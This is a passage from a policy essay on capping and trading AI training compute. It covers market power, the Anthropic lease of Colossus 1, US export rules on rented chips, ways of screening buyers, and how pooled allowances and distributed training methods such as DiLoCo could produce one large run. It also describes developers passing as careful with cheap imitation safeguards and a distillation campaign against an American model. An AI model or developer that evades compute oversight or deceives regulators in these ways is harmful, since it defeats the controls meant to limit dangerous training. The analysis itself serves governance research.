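4/c = 6(100 − a)/(100 − c)²

The left side is the value to A of one more unit, and the right side is its cost, including the higher price A pays on its other purchases.

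| A starts with | A ends with, if it takes the price as fixed | A ends with, if it uses its power |
|---|---|---|
| 25 | 40 | 36 |
| 40 | 40 | 40 |
| 60 | 40 | 47 |

The way a government hands out allowances affects who ends up with them. Equal shares would hold A back a little. Shares based on past use would help a developer that already had a lot of compute stay large.

Misiolek and Elder (1989), in *Exclusionary manipulation of markets for pollution rights*, added another motive. A firm that is also powerful in the market for its product may buy extra allowances, or refuse to sell spare ones, to raise its rivals' costs. Suppose A starts with 25 allowances and earns an extra 0.025 for each allowance its rivals lack, because some of their customers switch to A. The extra earnings exactly cancel A's reluctance to push up the price, and it ends with 40 allowances. If the extra is 0.05, A ends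 with about 44. Montero notes that exclusion can reduce or worsen the inefficiency Hahn identified, depending on who receives the allowances at the start.

Exclusion could work better with compute than with sulphur, because an AI developer that cannot get allowances has no scrubber to fall back on.

But Montero doubts that this motive changes trading much. If the large firm sells an allowance, its rivals can make more of the product and lower the product's price, which gives the firm a reason to sell fewer. On the other hand, rivals that expand production also need more allowances, so each sale lowers the allowance price by less. The large firm also has more allowances to spare if it restricts its own output. In his numerical example these effects cancel, and the large firm trades the same number of allowances as it would without power in the product market, even though the product and allowance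 prices are both above competitive levels. He concedes that the exact result depends partly on the numbers he chose.

If he is right, a regulator could not detect exclusion from purchases alone. Some large polluters in the American sulphur market were net buyers and sold their electricity in concentrated markets. Exclusion would produce that pattern, but Montero does not think the pattern proves anything. The evidence from California is stronger. Plants that sold into the state's electricity market received nearly 25% of the allowances for nitrogen oxides in the Los Angeles scheme, and Montero cites a 2008 study in which Kolstad and Wolak argue that utilities used those allowances to increase their power over electricity prices.

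Market power can also reduce trade. Montero describes a model by Malueg and Yates in which every trader is large. Buyers understate what they would pay and sellers overstate what they need, so fewer allowances change hands than in a competitive market. There are few frontier developers, so the same behavior could slow the movement of allowances toward the leader.

A large holder can also bank allowances for later use. Montero and Matti Liski found that a firm with a large enough share of the initial stock saves too many, which raises the early price and makes everyone else cut emissions more. In a compute market, such a firm would also have the most allowances left when better training methods had made each one more powerful.

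### What the uncapped market does

No cap exists, but developers already compete for a limited supply of chips. Epoch AI estimated in May 2026 how many H100-equivalents the five best-equipped developers could use at the end of 2025:

| Developer | H100-equivalents |
|---|---|
| OpenAI | about 1.7 million |
| Anthropic | probably 1 million or more |
| xAI | 600,000–700,000 |
| Google DeepMind | perhaps slightly under half of Google's 4 million |
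| Meta Superintelligence Labs | well below Meta's 2.3 million |

OpenAI had about 10–15% of the world's working AI compute, and OpenAI and Anthropic together had 15–20%. Much of the rest ran smaller companies' models or systems that recommend posts and adverts. No developer was close to the 40% that A ends up with.

However, the two leaders' compute is growing faster than the world's. OpenAI's roughly quadrupled from about 100,000 H100-equivalents in 2023 to 400,000 in 2024, while the world's stock tripled in 2025. If two companies with 20% of the total kept quadrupling their compute each year while the world's stock tripled, their share would double in two and a half years and reach about 80% within five. Epoch AI calls this a naive illustration and says there is too little data for a reliable trend. The leaders' growth would also have to slow as less of the world's compute remained in other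 hands.

This growth does not require anyone to shrink, because chipmakers keep adding to the supply. A developer that loses share may still have more chips than the year before. Under a fixed cap, if one developer's share rose from 20% to 80%, the others would together have to give up three-quarters of their compute.

Compute has also moved directly from one frontier developer to another. In *Higher usage limits for Claude and a compute deal with SpaceX*, Anthropic announced that it would rent all of Colossus 1, a Memphis data centre with more than 220,000 Nvidia chips. xAI, which had built the site mainly for its own model, Grok, was by then part of SpaceX, Elon Musk's rocket company.

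Anthropic was short of compute. According to Axios' *How Elon grew to love Anthropic* (2026), its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that it had planned for tenfold growth but that revenue and usage had grown at an annualised rate of 80-fold in the first quarter of 2026. xAI seems to have had more compute than it needed. The Miami Herald cites an internal memo that put xAI's chip utilisation at 11%, and The Decoder's *How Anthropic's 80x growth blew past its own infrastructure* suggests that Grok alone could not justify the cost of the site.

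SpaceX may also have had a technical reason to rent out the site. Constantin (2026), in *SpaceX rented Colossus 1 to Anthropic*, relays a Bloomberg report that SpaceX ran into delays and mismatched chips when it tried to link the site to its other data centres. This would also help explain the 11%, since the rate can be low because chips are waiting for data, even when there is demand for them. Either way, the chips were worth more to Anthropic than to SpaceX, which is the condition for a trade.

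The deal has grown quickly. SpaceX's prospectus, quoted in Willison (2026), listed a price of $1.25 billion a month through May 2029 for capacity at Colossus 1 and its successor, Colossus 2. According to IBTimes UK's *'Misanthropic and Evil'*, Anthropic had agreed by November to spend up to $120.5 billion through 2029 and expected to pay about $3.1 billion a month once it had all the capacity.

In the four-firm example, D gains the most from trade, by selling 60% of its allowances to stronger rivals. SpaceX has only partly followed this pattern, because it rented out one site but is training Grok 5 at another, Colossus 2. Epoch AI reports that it wants to expand Colossus 2 to about 1.4 million H100-equivalents. Under a fixed cap, SpaceX would have had to buy allowances from someone else to replace the site it rented out with a larger one.

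The lease is also easier to reverse than a sale. Either side can cancel on 90 days' notice once the initial periods end in early 2027. Musk says SpaceX may take the compute back if Anthropic's AI harms humanity. Willison (2026), in *Notes on the xAI/Anthropic data center deal*, expects Musk himself to interpret that condition. A developer that sold an allowance outright would have no right to cancel the deal or take the allowance back.

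### Reasons to expect less concentration

The highest bidder may want compute to serve customers rather than to train models. Anthropic said that Colossus 1 would serve Claude subscribers, and Tom's Hardware's *Musk's Colossus 1 AI supercomputer's inefficient mixed-architecture design* describes the site as suitable for inference after it proved unsuitable for training Grok. Such a buyer could hold more allowances without doing a larger training run. If each of the four firms used half of its original 25 units for training, the largest run would be 12.5 units. If firm A then bought 15 more units but used only a quarter of its 40 for training, its largest run would be 10 units.

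That is a good reason not to treat A's holding as its training run. But the companies with the most inference customers are mostly the ones that train frontier models, and an ordinary allowance would let them switch compute between inference and training. By renting Colossus 1 to serve customers, Anthropic may also have freed its other chips for research.

Diminishing returns are another limit on concentration, and the example already includes them. They are the reason A stops at 40 and does not buy all 100. How much they help depends on how quickly extra compute loses its value:

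| When a firm doubles its compute, the value of one more unit falls by | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 75% | 33 | 28 | 23 | 16 |
| 50% (the logarithmic case) | 40 | 30 | 20 | 10 |
| 29% | 53 | 30 | 13 | 3 |

The scaling law in the previous section is close to the middle row. With k = 0.05, each doubling of compute cuts the improvement from one more FLOP by about 52%. But profit may not follow a model's error closely, since customers may pay a lot for a small improvement that lets a model finish a job. Epoch AI observes that some innovations, such as the transformer, save proportionally more compute at larger scales, which would move the leaders toward the bottom row.

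Developers with less compute can also keep up by using it more efficiently. DeepSeek probably trained its reasoning model R1 with around a tenth of the compute behind OpenAI's o1, though the figure for o1 is speculative. Epoch AI examines whether such efficiency gains could make up for a tenfold gap in compute. That was roughly the gap in 2025 between Anthropic and the Chinese developers MiniMax and Zhipu AI (now Z.ai) combined.

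The paper gives reasons to doubt that smaller developers can catch up by inventing better methods faster. Experiments need compute, and the richest companies can pay for the best researchers. OpenAI and Google, which both have a lot of compute, developed scaling laws and reasoning models. Copying the leaders' discoveries helps smaller developers more than trying to out-invent them. A small academic team came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's protein-structure model, within seven months of its release. But a developer that copies a method still has to run its own training while the leader moves ahead, and the leader can copy the smaller developer's discoveries too.

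The most effective shortcut is distillation, in which a developer trains its model on a stronger model's output. DeepSeek distilled R1 into models of different sizes. On a mathematics test, R1 scored 79.8%, a distilled model with 32 billion active weights scored 72.6%, and one with 1.5 billion scored 28.9%. Epoch AI guesses that distillation can shrink a tenfold gap severalfold without closing it, and warns that distilled models may do worse outside the tests. Leading developers could also block distillation by keeping their best models private.

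This makes the leader's advantage smaller than its share of the allowances suggests, but it does not make trade safe. If harm depends on the most capable model, the leader's model is just as dangerous when others are close behind. If it depends on how many developers have dangerous models, followers who catch up increase the harm.

### Could a stronger leader be safer?

Concentration might make regulation easier. With a danger threshold of 25, trade leaves two developers to inspect instead of four. Amodei has proposed that independent evaluators work inside frontier companies with employee-like access, and he compares them to the federal supervisors stationed in large banks. If qualified evaluators are scarce, having fewer companies to cover would let them look more closely at each.

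The drawback is that a government may find it hard to stop a company it cannot replace. *Dario Amodei's AI Cartel*, an October 2026 opinion piece in The American Conservative, argues that as federal agencies and the military rely more on AI, the current suppliers could become "too big to fail". An inspector who finds a serious fault at a supplier has less freedom to shut it down if there are only two suppliers than if there are ten.

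A wide lead might also reduce the pressure to race. A developer with a rival just behind it may skip safety tests that take a month, while one that is a year ahead has time to run them. In the example with a prize, B gives up once A holds about 51 allowances, and A could then in principle slow down.

To gain its lead, A must first bid against the other firm and pay more for the extra compute than it is worth in ordinary use, so it has a strong reason to use what it bought. Its lead also lasts only until the next allowances go on sale. If the government gave each firm 25 allowances and banned trade, neither could get ahead by buying compute, although they would still compete on methods. A leader also faces foreign rivals that may not be under the cap. A wider lead could have benefits, but they are a weak reason to allow trade because the market does not ensure that the leader will spend its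 extra time on safety.

### Incumbents and antitrust law

The American Conservative mainly objects that limits on AI development would protect the companies that ask for them. Its article responds to Amodei's September 2026 essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, which called for the industry to slow down until safety research catches up. According to the article, compliance would cost a new company proportionally more, while the leaders could spend less on training without fear of being overtaken. The article compares the plan to the cartels that American industry formed with government help in the 1930s.

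Free allowances could create the same problem, although Amodei did not propose tradable allowances. Suppose a fifth firm, E, enters the four-firm market with no allowances and values compute exactly as C does. The price rises to 0.12, and C and E each end up with about 17 units. E pays 2 for its allowances, while C, which received 25 free, sells about 8 and earns 1. E is therefore 3 worse off than C because it entered later, even though both use the same amount of compute for the same purpose.

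An auction would remove this advantage, since both firms would pay 2. Trade helps E in this example, because E could not enter at all if the original firms held quotas they could not sell. The objection is therefore stronger against free allocation, and against a leader that hoards allowances, than against trading itself.

Companies could not set up such a market by themselves without legal risk. Holland & Knight, an American law firm, warns that an agreement among developers to slow down could violate the Sherman Act, the main American antitrust law. Courts treat some agreements between competitors to restrict output as illegal per se, meaning they condemn them without weighing the benefits. A safety motive would probably not save an agreement in this category. For other agreements, courts apply the "rule of reason" and weigh the benefits to competition against the harm.

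Amodei suggested that companies might coordinate limits on training compute, and acknowledged that this could require government mediation or an antitrust waiver. Holland & Knight says that existing legal protections for joint research would only partly cover such agreements. It adds that a court would view companies more favorably if they invest jointly in safety research but set their own timetables.

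A private market in allowances would be harder to defend under antitrust law than a simple promise to slow down, because competitors would have to agree on a total, divide it among themselves and then pay each other to use less. If Congress imposed the cap, developers would be obeying a law rather than making a deal, so a tradable cap probably needs legislation. A leading developer that bought allowances to keep compute from its rivals might still face an antitrust claim, but Montero's analysis suggests that trading records alone would not prove the claim.

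## Why does it matter who buys the compute?

A carbon market can be anonymous. A Polish steelworks can buy an allowance on an exchange without knowing who sold it, and the regulator records the new holder only to count allowances and prevent fraud. It doesn't matter how well the steelworks is run or which government it answers to, because its emissions warm the planet as much as the seller's would have. The four firms that shared 100 allowances also traded without regard to who the buyer was. Firm A bought the most because compute was worth the most to it, and it would have bought just as many if it had been careless with its models or if a hostile government had owned it.

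### What differs between buyers

Two developers with the same number of chips can create very different risks:

- One may test its models for dangerous abilities, monitor what the copies do and refuse harmful requests, while the other skips all of this.
- One may protect its weights better. Weights are a file, and anyone who copies the file gets the result of the training run without buying a single allowance.
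- They may have different purposes. The same chips can rank videos, search for new drugs or write exploits.
- One may answer to courts and auditors, while nobody can sue or inspect the other.
- They may belong to rival states.

A developer that wants more allowances can improve its safeguards and security and let inspectors in, but it can do little about the country it comes from.

Poor security can spread the abilities of a developer's models even if nobody steals the weights. ChinaTalk, a newsletter on China and technology, describes a campaign in which Alibaba collected 151 million exchanges with an American model, mainly on software engineering and long tasks. Anthropic says early evidence suggests its new defences have cut the data such campaigns collect by 90–99%, though it expects attackers to find ways around them. So the harm from an allowance can depend on how well the buyer guards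 its models, including those it sells to the public.

### A sale between rivals

Suppose a company in country X owns chips that will earn it $1 billion, and a company in rival country Y could earn $1.4 billion with them. If Y's company buys them for $1.2 billion, each company gains $200 million. But the chips also strengthen Y's army and intelligence services, and X's government would have paid $500 million to prevent that. Even after its company's $200 million gain, X as a whole is $300 million worse off. A third country that has a border dispute with Y may also lose, and it had no say in the deal.

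This is an externality, like the lung disease downwind of a power station. But nobody wants sulphur in the air, and Y's government gains from what X's government fears, so the two can't agree on a single damage function.

The formula for a non-uniformly mixed pollutant still works if countries take the place of towns. Let aᵢⱼ be the harm to country j from one unit of compute held in country i, with a negative value if the compute makes country j safer. If X is country 1 and Y is country 2, a sale of t units from X to Y changes the harm to country j by

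t × (a₂ⱼ − a₁ⱼ)

This is good for X and bad for Y. One-for-one trade would hurt someone unless every country were indifferent to which of the two held the compute.

ChinaTalk cites an IFP estimate that the top American developers have about 16 times as much compute as the Chinese ones, and that this alone should put them about 13 months ahead. If every doubling of the ratio adds the same amount of time to the lead, each adds about 3.25 months. The table starts with American developers holding 160 units of compute and Chinese developers holding 10.

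| | American compute | Chinese compute | Total | American lead from compute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before any trade | 160 | 10 | 170 | 13.0 months |
| One American developer sells 10 units to another | 160 | 10 | 170 | 13.0 months |
| An American developer sells 10 units to a Chinese one | 150 | 20 | 170 | 9.4 months |
| The same sale at a trading ratio of 3:1 | 130 | 20 | 150 | 8.8 months |

American developers give up about 6% of their compute in the one-for-one sale to China, and their lead shrinks by more than a quarter. A trading ratio shrinks it further, because the additional units come out of the developers' own stock. In the pollution example, by contrast, plant R gave up three tons for each extra ton from plant U, and the additional cuts compensated the people who breathed the air.

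The table leaves out copying. According to ChinaTalk, IFP estimates that distillation recovers about half of the 13 months, and Epoch AI finds that Chinese models have trailed American ones by about seven months on average. People could also disagree about whether a shorter American lead is harmful. An American official would consider it a loss and a Chinese official a gain, and a long American lead might or might not make the rest of the world safer.

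### Export controls before November 2026

Under American law, whether a sale of advanced AI chips is allowed already depends on who is buying. Since October 2022, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which runs export controls at the US Commerce Department, has restricted sales of these chips to China. In January 2025 it issued the AI Diffusion Rule, which required a licence to export them to any country. *Your Cloud Just Became A Border Crossing* (Buchanan Ingersoll & Rooney, 2026) explains that BIS was to judge each sale by its destination, the amount of compute and the security measures the buyer accepted. After industry and American allies protested, the Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule.

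In January 2026 BIS set conditions for exporting Nvidia's H200, a more powerful relative of the H100, to China (GovInfo, 2026). To protect the American lead, the exporter must certify that American customers have enough of the chips, and that making more for China will not use up factory capacity needed for similar or better chips for Americans. The buyer must also have "demonstrated sufficient security procedures". An independent laboratory tests the chip's performance, but the exporter, which profits from the sale, vouches for the buyer's security.

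According to CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce*, President Trump has also suggested letting China buy Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips, but only in two or three years, when Nvidia will be selling better ones. The delay makes sense only if relative position matters, because a Blackwell chip will perform as many operations in 2029 as it does now.

Chinese companies could apparently get around these controls by renting, in nearby countries, the chips they could not lawfully buy. A 2023 rule banned exports to third countries "for an entity" with headquarters in China, but did not specify whether this included renting computing time to one. Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand then became some of the world's largest importers of AI chips, according to National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026).

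### The rule on rented compute

On 16 November 2026 BIS released a rule to stop this. Anyone who supplies advanced chips to a foreign data centre now needs a licence if they know the data centre gives companies from certain countries access to more than a set amount of compute. The countries are Macau and those under an American arms embargo, including China, Russia, Iran and North Korea.

The threshold is 12 million units of "total processing performance". A chip's score is its peak speed, in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it works on. An H100 performs about 990 trillion 16-bit operations per second, which gives it a score of about 15,800, so the threshold is roughly 760 H100s. VOA's *US moves to restrict China's remote access to advanced SI chips* gives the same limit as about 330 of Nvidia's more advanced chips, which are faster. At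 40% of peak speed, 760 H100s could perform about 10²⁵ FLOP in a year, a hundredth of what a 10²⁷ FLOP run needs. Data centres that share workloads count as one towards the threshold.

BIS looks at where the customer's ultimate parent company has its headquarters, so a Singapore subsidiary of a Chinese company counts as Chinese. Renting through an intermediary does not avoid the licence requirement. According to Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026), the requirement also covers compute that someone else uses to train a model for a company that counts as Chinese.

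Suppliers have to find out who a data centre's customers are and who owns those customers. If the data centre can't or won't answer, the supplier must resolve the doubt before shipping anything. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) explains that chips already installed abroad can also come under the rule if their owner later rents them to a Chinese company, and that suppliers must warn buyers of this in advance.

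BIS made some exceptions:

- No licence is necessary for compute used only for commercial recommender systems, such as those that choose which videos or products to show someone, although the company must notify BIS. The exception does not extend to systems that include generative models.
- A Chinese company can still rent chips inside the United States, according to ChinaTalk, which expects BIS to clarify this.
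- Chips shipped to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil now need a licence because of the risk of diversion, but not if the buyer or its ultimate parent has its headquarters in the United States and the exporter reports the sale.

The rule took effect on 19 November, and BIS will accept comments until 19 January 2027. Data centres that were already renting to Chinese companies above the threshold have 90 days, or until mid-February, to obtain a licence. BIS will decide these applications case by case and, according to ChinaTalk, has not said which factors it will consider.

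The legal basis is uncertain. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) notes that BIS used to say its rules did not cover providing computing capacity, and had supported a bill to extend its authority. The House of Representatives passed that bill, the Remote Access Security Act, in January. BIS now says that renting to Chinese companies has been illegal since 2023. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) calls that position contestable.

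### How much compute do Chinese developers rent?

ChinaTalk estimates that chips rented abroad made up about a fifth of China's AI compute in November 2026. These chips sit in larger clusters than Chinese-made chips, so they account for about a third of the compute that Chinese developers could use to train the most advanced models, equivalent to some 1.2 million H100s. ChinaTalk describes these figures as illustrative, and in April it estimated that rented compute was more than a third of the total. IFP predicted that nearly a third of China's advanced compute would come from rentals by the end of 2027 and another 7% from smuggling, according to Hindustan Times' *China plays long game on US chip retaliation after Nvidia whiplash*.

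Demand was still growing when BIS acted. ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, and Alibaba had applied to put 1.12 million H200s in their own data centres in Malaysia, Indonesia and Thailand. BIS returned the applications without a decision. ChinaTalk calculates that approval would have added about as much compute as China rents in total.

ChinaTalk measures the rule's effect by how much later Chinese developers would reach a given level of compute. In its model, every ten percentage points of rented compute that the rule actually stops adds a little over a month of delay by the end of 2028. At that rate, stopping half of the rented compute would delay them by more than five months.

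A delay in chips probably causes a shorter delay in capability, because better methods also drive progress. If rented compute were a third of what Chinese developers could use, losing all of it would raise the American compute advantage from 16-fold to 24-fold. On the same assumption as in the table above, that would lengthen the American lead in capability from 13 months to about 15, before accounting for any copying.

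These estimates depend heavily on enforcement. Three data centres in Johor, Malaysia, hold about 94% of the overseas compute that Epoch AI tracks at sites linked to Chinese tenants, and this concentration should make it easier to monitor. But the company that runs the two largest sites gets 69% of its revenue from a customer that ChinaTalk believes is ByteDance, whose video feed is a recommender system. Chris McGuire, a guest on ChinaTalk's podcast, said that a broad reading of the exception could make it "a loophole you can drive a Mack truck through". Chips also reach Chinese companies through intermediaries that look harmless. American authorities have confirmed a criminal investigation of one company, Megaspeed, that reportedly bought at least $7.5 billion of Nvidia chips.

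### Can a multiplier price identity?

Under Christoph's risk multiplier, a careless developer could still buy compute but would need more permits per FLOP. Like any trading ratio, the multiplier works only if the regulator can find out how much damage each source does.

An AI developer's intentions are hidden from the regulator, and buying compute can change them. For example, a company that needs the regulator's goodwill while it is behind may care much less about it once it has bought enough compute to lead. By contrast, a regulator can measure the wind that carries pollution, and the wind doesn't depend on who holds the permits.

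Developers also have a reason to pretend to be careful, and the more a multiplier rewards care, the stronger that reason is. In the earlier example, a run of 10²⁷ FLOP required 50 permits from a careful developer and 200 from a careless one. At $1 million a permit, the careless developer saves $150 million if it can pass as careful. If real safeguards would cost it $200 million and a convincing imitation $20 million, it will buy the imitation.

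A multiplier can also go out of date after the sale, because a new owner may take over the company, a government may requisition its models, or an employee may leak the weights. The regulator can raise the multiplier for the next training run, but the model from the last run still exists. Trading ratios for pollution go out of date too, but last year's excess emissions do not produce further emissions.

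Rivalry between states is the hardest thing to price. If a government would refuse a sale at any price, the correct multiplier is infinite, which amounts to a ban. Governments would also choose different multipliers for the same developer, but a shared cap requires a single multiplier for each. The US might set 10 for a Chinese developer and 1 for an American one, while China might do the reverse.

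A multiplier is easier to defend when it depends on things that an inspector can check and a developer can fix. Inspectors can try to break into a network, count the chips in a building and confirm that a developer ran the tests it promised. A developer that did better on these checks would need to buy fewer permits. That would give it a reason to keep improving, whereas a pass mark gives it no reason to improve once it has passed. But a multiplier works only among buyers that the regulator would accept at all, so the regulator still has to decide who may buy.

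### Approved buyers and consent to resale

The simplest alternative is a list of approved buyers. Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Tougher Export Controls, New License Exceptions Aim to Protect AI* explains that, under the AI Diffusion Rule, companies from the United States and certain allied countries could qualify as "universal validated end users". A single authorisation would then have let them build data centres anywhere except in arms-embargoed countries. "National" validated end users could build only in specified places. BIS has abolished this scheme for data centres but still relies on lists elsewhere. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) describes an exception for preapproved parties in the United Arab Emirates and an "approved" or "authorized" status for companies that design advanced chips.

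A compute market could work the same way, with only listed developers allowed to trade and no restrictions on trades between them. Regulators would do the difficult checks once instead of at every sale. The drawback is that a listed developer could keep buying allowances without any further review of how many it holds.

The government could instead require its consent for each resale. Export controls already cover transfers within a country as well as across borders. Under American nuclear cooperation agreements, which are an older model, a country that buys reactor fuel needs American consent before passing it on to anyone else. Pollution regulators similarly allowed one-for-one trade but kept the power to forbid particular trades.

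Consent lets the regulator consider the buyer's existing compute, its latest security audit and any recent change of owner, but it is slow. ChinaTalk says that BIS takes much longer to process licences than it did a few years ago, and expects about a hundred more applications a year under the new rule. Such delays are manageable for a few large sales between frontier developers, but not for a market in which companies trade every day.

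### Non-proliferation agreements

Neither a list nor a consent rule binds other countries. If only the United States screens buyers, a company it rejects can look for a seller elsewhere. BIS has tried to deal with this by threatening countries that tolerate evasion. It may impose import restrictions or new licence requirements on them, or lower their export-control status, according to Legal 500's *Commerce Targets Remote Access To Advanced Chips* (2026). These threats work only as long as other countries need American chips.

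Governments could instead agree on who may hold large amounts of compute and promise not to supply anyone else. The obvious precedent is the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, which recognises five nuclear powers. The other members give up nuclear weapons and accept inspections in return for access to civilian nuclear technology and a promise that the five will work towards disarmament. A treaty on compute could offer excluded countries the use of finished models if they stay below a limit on training.

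The comparison with uranium is imperfect because most countries have little civilian use for highly enriched uranium, while every large economy wants AI chips. Inspectors can also tell reactor fuel from bomb-grade uranium, but a chip that serves a hospital one day could help train an AI model to design weapons the next. If an agreement includes two rival states, it must also specify how much compute each may buy from the other. The simplest answer is to give each state its own cap and prohibit trade between them, just as arms-control treaties can set separate missile limits for each country.

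### Regulating the developer

A government can also impose duties on a developer as a whole company, instead of attaching them to a model or an allowance. A developer above some size would have to secure its weights, let auditors in and control how it uses models internally, regardless of what it was training. California's SB 53 does this to a small extent, since its duty to publish a safety framework depends partly on a company's revenue.

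Such duties cover the experiments, research and inference that rules for a single training run miss. They also apply without a trade, so a developer that becomes reckless without buying allowances would still be accountable. The ultimate-parent test would help, because a developer could otherwise split itself into subsidiaries that each fell below the threshold.

Entity regulation makes trading safer, but it still matters who buys the compute. If every eligible buyer meets the same standards for security and testing, a sale between two of them does not move compute to a careless developer, but it can still move compute to a rival state or to the developer that already has the most. Bank regulators also face the problem of concentration. They impose stricter capital requirements on the largest banks, and a large bank cannot avoid these requirements by buying a smaller bank's good record.

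### The case against choosing buyers

Any rule about who may buy compute discriminates between buyers, and some countries will object. China's foreign ministry called the November rule "economic coercion and long-arm jurisdiction", according to *Chinese FM slams new US rule curbing China’s access to AI chips* in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times. Other countries have grounds to object too. Holland & Knight points out that chip designers from Israel, a close American ally, cannot qualify as "authorized" because of where they are based. India has a similar objection to the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which it has refused to sign partly because it considers a permanent division between nuclear and non-nuclear states unfair. A carbon market avoids this dispute because it lets anyone who pays emit.

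Politicians can also use the rules for other purposes. In November 2025 the United States suspended its Affiliates Rule for a year as part of trade talks with China, according to K&L Gates' *White House Announces One-Year Suspension Of BIS Affiliates Rule* (2025). The rule extended export restrictions on blacklisted companies to any business in which they owned at least half. The suspension lifted those restrictions from the subsidiaries, even though their ownership had not changed. A government could also tighten its rules for political reasons, for example by refusing allowances to a developer because its owner had criticised the president.

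Published criteria, written reasons and a right of appeal would make this harder. The November rule lists what BIS will weigh before it licenses chip shipments to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, including national security and how well the country controls its own exports. It gives no such factors for data centres that rent to Chinese companies. The Treasury and the National Security Council directed the rule's drafting, although the Commerce Department has to enforce it. A week later, ChinaTalk reports, Trump successfully pressed Nvidia's board to reinstate Jensen Huang, a prominent supporter of chip sales to China, as chief executive. ChinaTalk considers enforcement uncertain as a result.

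There is also no agreed judge of which buyers are safe. John Moolenaar, who chairs the House committee on China, calls the country "our foremost enemy" in a statement on the rule (Select Committee on the CCP's *Commerce Rule Closes Loophole China Was Exploiting* (2026)). Chinese officials call the same restrictions abuse. Technical experts could settle whether a developer's network is secure, but not whether its government deserves to lead. The practical response is to judge only what experts can check and leave the balance between states to negotiation.

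A more basic objection is that no single holder deserves enough trust, however good its record. Even a careful developer can lose control of a model, and a company that behaves well with rivals close behind may behave worse without them. Screening buyers adds to the problem by leaving fewer of them. In the four-firm market, free trade gave firm A 40 of the 100 allowances. If the regulator approves only A and B and lets them buy the whole supply, A ends up with about 57 and B with 43. A limit on what any one developer may hold would prevent this concentration without anyone having to judge the developer's character, but it would not stop a thief from copying the weights or settle how much compute rival states should have.

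## Can many small allowances be combined into one large training run?

A limit on how many allowances each developer may hold would stop one firm from buying most of the market, but several developers could still pool their allowances to train one model. Because nobody sells an allowance in this arrangement, the regulator's register of holders would not change.

Pollution regulators have no reason to object to pooled allowances. If the owners of stations A and B run them as one business, the stations still emit 100 tons under 100 allowances and do the same damage. The original rules of the European carbon market let governments approve pools of installations, with a trustee who handed in the allowances for all of them. But if the harm from AI depends on the largest training run, pooling can cause the harm that small allowances are meant to prevent.

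Suppose ten developers hold 10 units of compute each, and a run becomes dangerous at 50 units.

| | Total compute | Largest run | Developers with a dangerous model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each trains alone | 100 | 10 | 0 |
| One buys the other 90 units | 100 | 100 | 1 |
| All ten pool | 100 | 100 | 10 |

If ten developers pool their allowances, they can carry out a training run as large as one developer could by buying all ten allowances. Under the most common methods, every participant has a full copy of the model, so ten developers, rather than one, end up with the dangerous model. The start-up Pluralis Research uses a different method, which splits the model so that each participant holds only a part. A rule that requires consent for each resale would not prevent pooling, because no allowances are resold.

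### How separate sites train one model

In *Distributed and Decentralised Training*, Kryś, Sharma and Egan (2025) distinguish two arrangements that people often confuse. Training is "distributed" when one organisation coordinates several sites, and "decentralised" when a community contributes the chips and no central body coordinates them. A pool could take either form, such as three companies with a contract or hundreds of strangers online. Both forms use largely the same techniques.

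The usual technique is data parallelism, in which every site trains its own copy of the model on different data:

1. Every site starts with an identical copy.
2. Each site takes its share of a batch of examples and calculates how to change each weight to reduce the error. These changes, one for each weight, make up the gradient.
3. The sites exchange their gradients and average them.
4. Every site applies the average to its copy, so that the copies stay identical, and moves on to the next batch.

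Step 3 takes a lot of communication because the gradient is as large as the model and the sites exchange it after every batch. DeepSeek-V3 has 671 billion weights, and its training took about 235,000 updates. Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) calculates that over a home connection that uploads 60 million bits per second, each exchange would take about eight days and the whole run about 5,000 years.

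A rich company can train one model across distant data centres by linking them with dedicated fibre. Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI’s power problem?* describes a hypothetical run across 23 sites in the eastern United States, joined by 4,800 km of fibre. Each batch would take about five seconds to process, and the exchange of data between sites would take less than a quarter of a second, so distance would add at most five days to a 100-day run. The run would use 5 × 10²⁸ FLOP, a hundred times as much as xAI's Grok 4. The network would cost about $410 million, adding less than 1% to the cost of building the data centres. Nvidia has tested a similar method on a model with 340 billion weights, using two data centres 1,000 km apart.

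Participants without such cables have to communicate less. Douillard, Feng and colleagues (2023), in *DiLoCo*, let each site train by itself for long stretches:

1. Every site receives the current shared model.
2. Each site trains its copy on its own data for H steps without contacting the others.
3. Each site works out the difference between the weights it started with and the weights it has now, and sends that difference.
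4. The system averages the differences and uses the average to update the shared model. It also applies momentum, which carries part of the earlier updates forward. Then the cycle starts again.

If θ stands for the shared weights and θᵢ for the weights at site i after its H steps, the average difference across k sites is

Δ = [(θ − θ₁) + (θ − θ₂) + … + (θ − θₖ)] / k

Sites spend more of their time training when they exchange data less often. In an example from Kryś and colleagues, a training step takes four seconds and an exchange over the internet takes 60, so sites that exchange after every step spend only 6.25% of their time training. If they exchange after every 500 steps, they train for 2,000 seconds and then wait for 60, which raises the figure to 97%.

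Later methods also shrink each message. *Covenant-72B* (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, 2026) divides the weights into blocks of 4,096 and sends only the 64 largest changes in each block. Each change takes 2 bits for its size and 12 for its position, so a block needs 896 bits instead of 131,072, about 146 times fewer. Each site records what it left out and adds it to later messages. Because the sites also train for 30 steps between messages, they send roughly 4,400 times less data than if they exchanged full gradients at every step.

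The newest methods remove the need for sites to wait for one another. *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (Douillard, Rush and colleagues, 2026) describes a version developed at Google, in which a central program merges whatever updates have arrived and gives more weight to sites that have processed more data. Sites can use different generations of chips and can join after training has begun. In one experiment, the number of sites rose from 4 to 16 for part of the run, and training finished in 62% of the normal time. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) reports that this method trained a model with 12 billion weights across four American regions, over links of 2–5 billion bits per second and with 236 times less bandwidth than synchronised training. Because sites can join during a run, a regulator's list of participants may be wrong a week after training starts.

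### How much efficiency a pool loses

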